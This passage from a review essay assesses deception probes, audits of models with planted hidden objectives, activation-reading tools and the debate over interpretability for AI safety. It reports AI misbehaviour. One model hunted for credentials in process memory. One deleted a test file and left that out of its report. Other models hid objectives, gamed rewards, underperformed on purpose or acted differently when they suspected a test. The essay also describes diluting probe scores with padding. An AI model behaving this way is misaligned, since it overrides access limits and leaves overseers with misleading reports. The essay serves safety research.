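A separate language model that read the chain of thought was best at detecting the trained lies, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. But it had an unfair advantage, because the researchers had used the chain of thought to select the lies. Cooney and colleagues regard this as a general problem. Researchers must detect a lie by some method to prove that a test model is lying, so the tests leave out lies that no current method can detect.

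### One kind of deception or several

Probes may transfer badly because different kinds of deception have little in common inside the model. In that case, developers would need a separate probe for each kind. Or the probes may have learned incidental features of a narrow training set, and training them on more varied examples would be enough. Two studies from 2026 give conflicting evidence about which explanation is right.

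Natarajan and colleagues kept Apollo's method but varied the pair of instructions that tells the model to be honest or deceptive. Some of their pairs described a particular kind of deception, such as bluffing, concealment or telling part of the truth. On Gemma 2 9B, the choice of instructions explained about 71% of the variation in the probes' scores, while the layer and the set of facts each explained less than 3%. Across ten test sets, the average results were:

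| Probe | Mean AUROC | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo's original instructions | 0.689 | |
| Best single probe for all test sets | 0.721 | 0.032 |
| Best probe for each test set | 0.797 | 0.108 |

They concluded that developers should decide which kind of deception worries them most and train a probe for it. The largest gain was on a part of MASK where models contradict facts they know. Instructions about dishonesty under pressure scored 0.697 there, compared with 0.374 for Apollo's instructions.

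The gain of 0.108 is an upper estimate, because Natarajan and colleagues chose the best probe for each test set after seeing the results. The best of 23 probes will usually beat an average one partly by luck, even if the kinds of deception do not matter. The gain of 0.032 may be too low, because the researchers selected the single probe on only three datasets. At least two of these rely on instructions to lie, so the probe may not have been the best choice for subtler cases. Their tests on artificial data do suggest that matched probes often do better when developers know the kind of deception in advance.

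In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) concludes that deception probes are fragile because their training data is narrow, not because the activations lack the necessary information. On four sizes of Gemma 3, probes for instructed lies had AUROCs of at least 0.998 on ordinary text. When the model wrote in unusual styles, such as a pirate's or a poet's, the scores dropped sharply, falling to chance on the largest model. Kumar then added examples in four styles to the training data and tested the probes on four other styles. The mean AUROC on those was 0.979 for the model with 4 billion parameters and 0.983 for the largest, with 27 billion.

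The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Kumar varied the style of the lies but not the kind. When Kumar trained probes on one kind of deception and tested them on another, the results resembled those of Natarajan and colleagues. On the largest model, a probe trained on false answers to factual questions had an AUROC of 0.147 on MASK, and a probe trained on MASK had an AUROC of 0.402 on the factual questions. Varied training can evidently make a probe robust to style, but neither result shows that it would help with an unfamiliar kind of lie. When Cooney and colleagues trained Apollo's probe on a more varied set, its median balanced accuracy on prompted lies fell slightly, from 0.84 to 0.81.

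Kumar also found that in 29% to 41% of the supposedly deceptive examples, the model had ignored the instruction to lie and answered correctly. The probes scored these correct answers almost the same as real lies, so they may be detecting an intention to deceive that the model failed to carry out, or only the instruction to deceive. If they detect the instruction, an AUROC of 0.983 is little evidence that they would catch a model that deceives on its own initiative, because there would be no instruction to detect.

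### When deception is rare

Test sets often contain about as many lies as honest answers, but deception by a deployed model would probably be rare. Suppose that one answer in 10,000 is deceptive, and that a detector catches 95% of deceptive answers and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. In a million answers, the expected numbers are:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 95 | 5 | 100 |
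| Honest | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 flags are correct, or 0.94%. In general, if a share π of answers is deceptive, the detector catches a share c of those, and it wrongly flags a share f of honest answers, the share of flags that are correct is

cπ / (cπ + f(1 − π))

When π is very small, the false-alarm rate matters far more than the catch rate. Catching every deceptive answer would raise the share of correct flags only from 0.94% to 0.99%. For half of the flags to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only about one in 10,500 honest answers. To measure a rate that low, a developer would have to run the detector on tens of thousands of honest answers, including the kinds of fiction and role-play that set off existing probes.

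A second detector could check the flagged answers. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, about 90 deceptive answers and 100 honest ones would remain, so 47% of the flags would be correct. Mallen and colleagues similarly argue that a probe no more accurate than other evidence is still useful if its errors are different. Two probes trained on the same instructions to be honest or deceptive would probably share many mistakes, so the second would remove far fewer false alarms.

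Even the single detector would make a search much easier, because about 1% of the answers would be flagged and these would include 95% of the deceptive ones. Checking the flagged answers would take around 840 hours at five minutes each. Reviewers may not recognise a lie, though, if it concerns something only the model knows. They also couldn't tell from the number of flags that anything was wrong. A completely honest model would produce about 10,000 flags per million answers, and that number would often vary by 100 or more by chance, so 10,094 would look normal.

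## Audits of models with planted objectives and of released models

A lie detector classifies one answer at a time, whereas auditors look for any hidden tendency in a model that its developer would want to know about. They may not know what kind of tendency to expect. To measure how well audits work, researchers plant a tendency in a model and see whether auditors who don't know what it is can find it.

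### The 2025 auditing game

In the best-known audit of this kind, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to hack its rewards, or exploit flaws in how its answers are scored. They did this partly with documents that described the behaviour, and they also trained the model to conceal this objective when questioned. Three of four teams of human auditors found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

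In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that some of the teams had used interpretability tools productively. The tools can therefore help an audit succeed, but those teams might have succeeded without them. Four teams are also too few for a reliable estimate of how often audits succeed.

People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic therefore built language-model agents to do the auditing. According to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), one agent found seven of ten planted behaviours by holding hundreds of conversations with a model in parallel, without needing access to its activations. But in a game that Taylor and colleagues ran in 2025, auditors who could see only the models' outputs failed to identify the models that were deliberately doing badly on tests.

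### Internal and behavioural tools on 56 models

Sheshadri and colleagues compared the two kinds of tool on a much larger set of models. They planted 14 behaviours in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents that described it. The researchers then trained the models not to confess, either by a milder method that used rewritten answers that revealed nothing, or by a stronger one that also penalised the original confessions. The combinations gave 56 models (14 × 2 × 2).

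The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always hold ordinary conversations with the model it was auditing, and in most runs it had one other tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour. It audited every model 16 times with each tool.

Three of the behavioural tools change how the model produces text. Prefilling forces the model to start its answer with chosen words, user sampling has it write the user's next message, and text completion has it continue plain text outside any conversation. In the "scaffolded" versions of these tools, another language model writes many varied inputs and the auditor receives all the results.

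| Auditor's tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Conversation only | 35.5% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Without scaffolding, the auditor scored about 35% with the same three behavioural tools, no better than with conversation alone. It often failed to use the tools well, and it never tried text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

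The internal tools included steering, sparse autoencoders (SAEs), and activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words. Their effect depended on the model's training. On models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confessions, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models that had learned from conversations, with the same milder training, the rate stayed around 34%. After the stronger training, the internal tools lowered the success rate by almost four percentage points on both kinds of model.

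One planted behaviour was scepticism towards AI regulation. On one version of this model, the auditor found the behaviour in one of 16 runs with conversation alone, eight with an SAE, 14 with activation oracles and 15 with scaffolded prefilling, the best result. The SAE showed active features for AI governance and criticism of government, which led the auditor to ask about AI policy. No internal tool helped with the model that was positive only towards Anthropic researchers. User sampling, in which the model is asked to write the user's part, revealed that behaviour because the model invented users who worked at Anthropic.

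Auditors did not always guess correctly when they had useful evidence. One model was trained to cheat on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected answers. SAE features from this model referred to the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the auditor who saw them asked general questions about puzzles and code. Testing a tool on its own can therefore overstate how much it helps in an audit.

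Steering towards honesty, which was meant to reveal what a model was hiding, had a more serious problem. Steered models often confessed to misbehaviour they did not exhibit, partly because of the steering itself, and the auditor wasted time on these false leads.

### When internal access adds something

An internal tool may appear to uncover something the auditor could have learned by asking the model. Suppose a model has a hidden bias towards applicants from one town, which its answers reveal if someone asks in the right way. An auditor given both an SAE and better questions may succeed because of the questions. *Pando* (2026) is a benchmark designed to separate the effect of the tool from that of the questions. It compares internal tools with behavioural methods that have the same budget and the same record of questions and answers. It also varies whether the model explains its decisions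 truthfully, misleadingly or not at all.

Prompting did at least as well as every internal method when the explanations were truthful. When the explanations were missing or misleading, most internal methods still failed, but some helped, especially those that use gradients to measure how much each part of the input affects the decision. This supports a limited version of the safety argument for interpretability, because internal access matters most when a model misleads its auditors.

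*How to train your model organism* (2026) similarly found that among clinical models with planted biases, the more often a model mentioned its bias in its own text, the more often an auditor without internal tools found it (correlation 0.79). All three internal tools helped on models with a racial bias, but steering lowered the auditor's score by 0.21 on models with an age bias. A developer who tested the tools only on racial bias would overestimate how well they work.

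All these models learned their behaviour through narrow fine-tuning, which may make them unusually easy to audit, as may also have been true of the sleeper agents. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that nobody knows whether a tool's advantage on planted behaviours carries over to behaviours that arise naturally. The benchmarks may also understate what an audit can do, because the auditor in *AuditBench* was much weaker than the best models of 2026.

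Anthropic has tested its pre-release audit on models whose objectives were already known. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage the company but did not train them to hide it. A person working with an automated auditor identified all three and did not flag two harmless models. This is good evidence that the audit would catch a model that sabotages openly. The results of the stronger training in *AuditBench* suggest that a model that conceals its aims is harder to find.

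### Features in Claude Mythos Preview

A released model has no planted objective to check the findings against. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview contains one of the most detailed published uses of interpretability tools on such a model. Anthropic released the model to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. Most of the experiments used earlier versions, which behaved worse than the final version.

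Anthropic trained an SAE on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model and looked for features for concepts such as deception, unsafe behaviour and distress. During the later stages of training, it regularly sampled records of the model at work and flagged those in which one of these features was more active than in 99% of a comparison set. Another Claude model grouped the flagged records and removed uninteresting ones, such as those where Mythos Preview was only reading about deception or writing fiction. People reviewed the most worrying groups. Training against a detector's readings can make them less reliable, and Anthropic states that it never used feature activations as a direct training signal.

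In one flagged record, Mythos Preview needed to delete some files but had no tool for it, so it emptied them. A feature that Anthropic had labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active. In another case, from Anthropic's internal use, the model lacked the credentials to sign a piece of code. It searched the computer for them and finally tried to extract them from the memory of a running program. Features for security risks and unsafe code were active as it did so.

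A feature's label is a person's or a model's summary of the texts that activate it most strongly, and it can easily imply more than those texts support. An "unsafe code" feature might be active because the model recognises that its action is dangerous, or because the commands it is writing resemble those in descriptions of computer attacks. In the credentials case, Anthropic wrote that the tools gave no clear evidence that the model knew its actions were wrong, but did indicate some awareness that they might be unsafe.

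Researchers tested the "unsafe and risky code" feature by steering the model just after it had started to look for credentials. When they suppressed the feature, the model searched less and tried to finish the task by ordinary means. When they amplified it moderately, the model also searched less, but because it more often stopped, called the task unsafe and refused. In some other situations, moderate amplification increased misbehaviour and only stronger amplification led to refusals. Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the forbidden action and its badness, so slight amplification can prompt the action while strong amplification triggers the model's tendency to refuse.

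The system card reports less credential hunting after the risk features were suppressed. The blog Astral Codex Ten instead said that blocking these features made the model more aggressive, because it could no longer think that an action was too risky. That result would be a warning against removing "bad" features, but the system card does not report it.

Other directions had effects that their names don't suggest. Steering towards "peaceful" and "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission. Steering towards frustration or paranoia had the opposite effects. A developer who steered a model towards calm, hoping to make it safer, could have made it more likely to take destructive actions.

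### Evaluation awareness without an answer key

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better in the test than elsewhere. Researchers can see that a model suspects a test if it writes this down. Anthropic used two methods to look for cases where the model suspected a test but did not write this down.

The first was a probe built from prompts that described the same situations with and without a statement that they were tests. The second was an activation verbaliser, a version of the model trained to describe activations briefly in words. It described the activations at the start of each of the model's turns, and a grader decided whether each description referred to an evaluation.

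After they removed scenarios that openly mentioned testing, the verbaliser and the model's own text together gave this result for turns in automated safety tests:

| Evidence that the model took the situation for a test | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| None | 83.0% |
| Ambiguous | 9.4% |
| Some, usually not in the model's text | 7.6% |

The verbaliser found such evidence in only seven of about 2,700 turns (roughly 0.3%) from Anthropic's internal use of the model for programming. The difference shows that the descriptions respond to something about the test scenarios. But a verbaliser is itself a language model, and it could recognise from the activations that a scenario is artificial. It might then write "safety evaluation" whether or not the audited model had drawn that conclusion.

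The probe's results were inconclusive. Anthropic describes the probe as somewhat noisy and only weakly correlated with the verbaliser. It was trained on prompts that explicitly said they were tests, and unspoken suspicion may look different in the activations. The system card presents four conversations that both methods flagged, with the probe's reading in the top 5%. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because even independent methods would both flag about 0.4% of turns (0.076 × 0.05), or 38 in every 10,000, so a developer who searched enough conversations could find such examples by chance.

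The best evidence comes from an intervention in which researchers suppressed three directions, related to being tested, being monitored, and behaving differently when observed. As a control, they used directions from irrelevant pairs of sentences, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. Suppressing the three directions made the model write less about being tested and moderately increased its misbehaviour. The largest increase was in its willingness to help with harmful requests. Deception increased only slightly, and no conversation scored above 4 out of 10 for it. Even with the three directions suppressed, the model misbehaved less than two earlier Claude models did without steering.

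The directions affect the model's behaviour in tests, and some of its good results may depend on them. The experiment does not show how often the model would misbehave if it did not suspect a test. Astral Codex Ten points out that the suppression could have removed 1% of the model's evaluation awareness or all of it. The suppression may also have made the model less cautious in general.

Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 reports that the model still sometimes takes reckless actions and that its internals indicate awareness that these actions are transgressive. It also reports significant rates of evaluation awareness that the model does not always put into words. These findings are useful leads for an investigation, but, as with earlier models, no one has an independent record of what the model "knew" to check them against.

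### Probes for Gemini

Google uses probes for a narrower purpose, for which labels are available. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes probes that detect attempts to misuse Google's Gemini models and reports that the findings informed the probes Google has deployed against cyberattacks.

Probes are attractive mainly because they need little compute. They reuse activations that Gemini has already computed, while a separate language model that reads every conversation for misuse has to run all its own layers. If an activation has 4,000 numbers, a linear probe needs about 4,000 multiplications per token, while a separate model with ten billion parameters needs about ten billion. The best probes performed about as well as classifiers based on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro with a fraction of the compute, and better than classifiers based on the smaller Flash Lite.

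Long conversations were the hardest case for the probes. Suppose that 50 tokens about an attack each score 1 and all other tokens score 0. The average score is 0.1 in a prompt of 500 tokens, but 0.0005 in a prompt of 100,000 tokens, so an attacker could hide a request by surrounding it with harmless text. Taking the highest score avoids this dilution, but a longer prompt contains more harmless tokens that might score high by accident. The researchers designed a new family of probes, MultiMax, which was more accurate on long prompts than probes that average over tokens.

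They also found that probes with the same design but different random starting points varied a good deal in performance. Training many probes and keeping those that did best on validation data also improved results on separate test data. The score of a single trained probe may therefore partly reflect luck.

Using a probe this way requires few of the assumptions involved in reading a model's beliefs, because the probe only has to flag attacks. It could still miss a new kind of attack, but its owners can discover such failures by having people examine and label the requests it missed.

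### Descriptions of activations in words

A probe answers one question that a researcher chose in advance, whereas an activation oracle accepts any question. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), researchers run the target model on a text and record some of its activations. They then write a prompt for the oracle that names the layer, contains one placeholder token for each activation, and ends with a question, such as whether the text is favourable. When the oracle processes the prompt, they insert the recorded activations at the placeholders, without giving the oracle the original text.

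The model that reads the activations is trained on questions with known answers. It learns to classify the text, predict the words before or after the recorded activations, and answer questions about instructions the target model received. It is then tested on information that the text does not contain, such as a secret the target model learned through fine-tuning. As with probes for truth, the labeled cases differ in kind from the cases of interest.

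An oracle is also a powerful probe. Hewitt and Liang worried that a probe with one hidden layer might learn a grammatical category itself rather than find it in the representation. An oracle has billions of parameters and has learned much about the world before it receives any activations. If the activations reveal only that a text concerns Paris and a tower, the oracle can add the Eiffel Tower, France and the euro from its training. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) cites evidence that such descriptions can reflect the describing model's own knowledge.

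Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in 2026, replace labelled questions with a test of reconstruction. As *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) explains, they consist of two language models. A verbaliser turns an activation h into a text z, and a reconstructor turns z back into an activation ĥ. Training rewards both for making ĥ close to h. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained,

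FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation and E stands for the average over many activations. If activations lie at an average squared distance of 10 from h̄, and the reconstructions have an average squared error of 3, the score is 0.7. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reported scores of 0.6 to 0.8 on large Claude models.

A high score means that the text carries information about the activation, but its statements need not be true. Suppose a model is processing a recipe for apple pie and the verbaliser writes "a recipe for lemon cake, in a list of desserts". The reconstructor can use "recipe" and "desserts" to reconstruct most of the activation, so the mistake about the cake lowers the score only slightly. In principle, the two models could even come to use "lemon" as a private code for something else. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions were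 readable and informative but made false claims about the input at a rate that did not fall with further training.

Researchers therefore need to check the descriptions in other ways. *Understanding Confabulation* distinguishes whether a reader can predict things about the hidden source from the description alone and whether the source supports each claim in the description. The lemon cake example would do fairly well on the first check and fail part of the second. Neither check covers the case that matters most for safety, in which the verbaliser reports a thought that appears nowhere in the text.

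In one case from the system card for Mythos Preview, the model had to repair five failing tests without modifying the test files. Its repair broke another test, so it deleted that test's file and did not mention the deletion in its report. The model wrote nothing about grading, but the verbaliser's descriptions referred to a grader on about 10% of the tokens, with phrases such as "worry about 'penalized for deleting tests'". The SAE showed a feature for knowingly breaking rules but none for graders. Anthropic was inclined to trust the verbaliser's descriptions because so many of them agreed, and suspected that the SAE was too small to have learned a feature for graders.

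That may be right, but the task instructions had told the model that most of its reward would come from making the tests pass. A verbaliser that recovered this instruction and the deletion from the activations could have invented the worry that connects them. Agreement across many tokens does not rule this out, because all the descriptions come from the same verbaliser and the same context. Anthropic did not test whether the apparent thoughts about a grader affected what the model did. Its general position is that verbalisers may invent details, but that a recurring concept is solid evidence that the activations represent it.

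*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) tested four oracles on models fine-tuned to hold a secret word that never appeared in their output. The oracles' numerical confidence ratings were not a useful guide to whether their answers were right. When the auditor could list the possible words in advance, having the oracle score each one worked best. When the oracle had to answer freely, the best guide was how often it gave the same answer in twenty attempts. Consistency separated right from wrong answers here because the researchers knew the secret words and could calibrate the measure on five of them, but an oracle asked about an unknown plan could repeatedly give the same wrong answer.

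### The global workspace paper

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues, 2026) takes a different approach that does not train a reader at all. Its tool, the Jacobian lens, measures which words an activation is disposing the model to say, now or later. In simplified form, it computes a direction for each word,

d(word) = average over many contexts of ∂s(word)/∂h

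Here s is the model's output score for the word, and ∂s/∂h lists how much s would change if each number in the activation h increased slightly. To read a new activation, researchers measure how far it lies along each word's direction.

The average removes connections that hold only in particular contexts. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a British writer on the Napoleonic Wars, for whom the idea of an enemy makes the word "France" more likely. Suppose an activation had one number for France and one for enemies, and the changes were (2, 0) in 99 texts out of a hundred and (2, 3) in the other. The average would be (2, 0.03), so the direction for "France" would hardly depend on enemies.

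Gurnee and colleagues call the set of representations that the lens finds the J-space. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) write in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that it appears in a band of intermediate layers. The paper compares the J-space to the global workspace in a theory of the human brain. In that theory, a small part of the brain's activity becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning while the rest stays unconscious.

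In experiments on the J-space, Claude named concepts that were active there when researchers asked what it was thinking about. When they asked it to think about a topic, that topic became active. Researchers also asked which currency people use in the country that contains the Eiffel Tower, and "France" became active although the word appeared in neither the question nor the answer. When they replaced "France" with "China" in the J-space, Claude gave China's currency.

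The lens is less likely than a verbaliser to supply the structure it reports. It has no labels to memorise and no knowledge of its own, because its directions come from the model's own computation. But some of the results are partly built into the method. The direction for "China" is defined as the one that makes the model more likely to say "China", so adding it should make the model report thinking about China. The currency experiment is stronger evidence. The inserted word is not the answer, so later layers must have used the concept to work out the answer.

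The researchers supply the vocabulary. The lens can only show concepts that the model has a word for, so a plan that no single word describes would appear as a handful of related words at best. These words identify concepts but don't show the model's attitude towards them, as in Chalmers's example of "kill" and "humans". The theory also implies that most of a model's processing takes place outside the J-space, where the lens can't read it. If deception developed there by habit, as playing dead does in an opossum, the lens might not show it.

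Dehaene and Naccache, neuroscientists who study the theory in people, discussed the work with Lindsey while it was in progress, and it changed partly in response to their questions. Their commentary is therefore informed but not fully independent. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an outside explanation, reproduces a small example on an openly available model and concludes that the findings neither demonstrate nor rule out subjective experience in Claude. Safety auditors do not need to settle that, but they would need to know how often dangerous reasoning, as distinct from ordinary reasoning, passes through the J-space.

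### The dispute over interpretability's value for safety

Amodei had argued for this research in 2025, saying that developers cannot reliably predict the behaviour of a model whose mechanisms they did not design, and that behavioural tests are an unreliable way to find deception. He thought researchers therefore needed something like a brain scan, so that they could diagnose a model, retrain it and examine it again. He expected this "MRI for AI" within five to ten years but feared that very powerful systems would arrive sooner. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

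Researchers had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but he thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. By those figures, they had found at most about 3% of the concepts.

Less than a month later, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argued that the programme rests on a mistake. They thought nobody should expect to understand a large model from its smallest parts, just as meteorologists do not predict the weather by following every molecule. A model's weights can take up a terabyte, but an explanation that a person can grasp is about a paragraph long. If such a short summary captured everything important, the model would not need to be so large. A summary that leaves out the exceptions is of little use for safety, because dangerous behaviour is often among them.

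They also pointed out that researchers had repeatedly announced that a neuron or circuit had a single clear role, and others had then found exceptions. In March 2025, Google DeepMind reduced its work on mechanistic interpretability after disappointing results with SAEs, which had done worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' requests.

The argument about size is strong against the hope of a complete explanation, but weaker against a search for one specific problem. A doctor can find a tumour without a full account of the patient's body. The judgement that the returns had been "roughly nonexistent" also came before the audits of 2026, in which tools that examine a model's internals found some planted behaviours that conversation missed. But cheaper behavioural tools usually found those behaviours too, so the newer evidence only partly counters that judgement.

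Hendrycks and Hiscott recommended representation engineering, which Hendrycks had helped develop. It doesn't require explaining every neuron, but it works only if the contrasting prompts it uses isolate the intended concept. The false confessions in *AuditBench* came from a method of this kind.

Many researchers have since moved towards a position between the two. In their survey, Barez and colleagues distinguish an "ambitious" orientation, in which researchers seek a complete account of a model's mechanisms, from a "pragmatic" one, in which they choose measurable safety-related tasks and judge methods by how much they help. Google's probes for Gemini fit the pragmatic description well, as does much of the work on Mythos Preview. Anthropic used verbalisers in that work, although it classes them as non-mechanistic and cannot explain how they produce their descriptions.

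A pragmatic researcher can drop a method that does worse than a simple baseline, as Google DeepMind did. This approach works best when the correct answers are known, as they are for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks and for audits of planted behaviours. Researchers don't have such answers for a released model's unspoken suspicions, so they have to choose a substitute task and argue that success on it carries over. To do so, they must again assume that a method fitted to cases people can label also works on cases they cannot.
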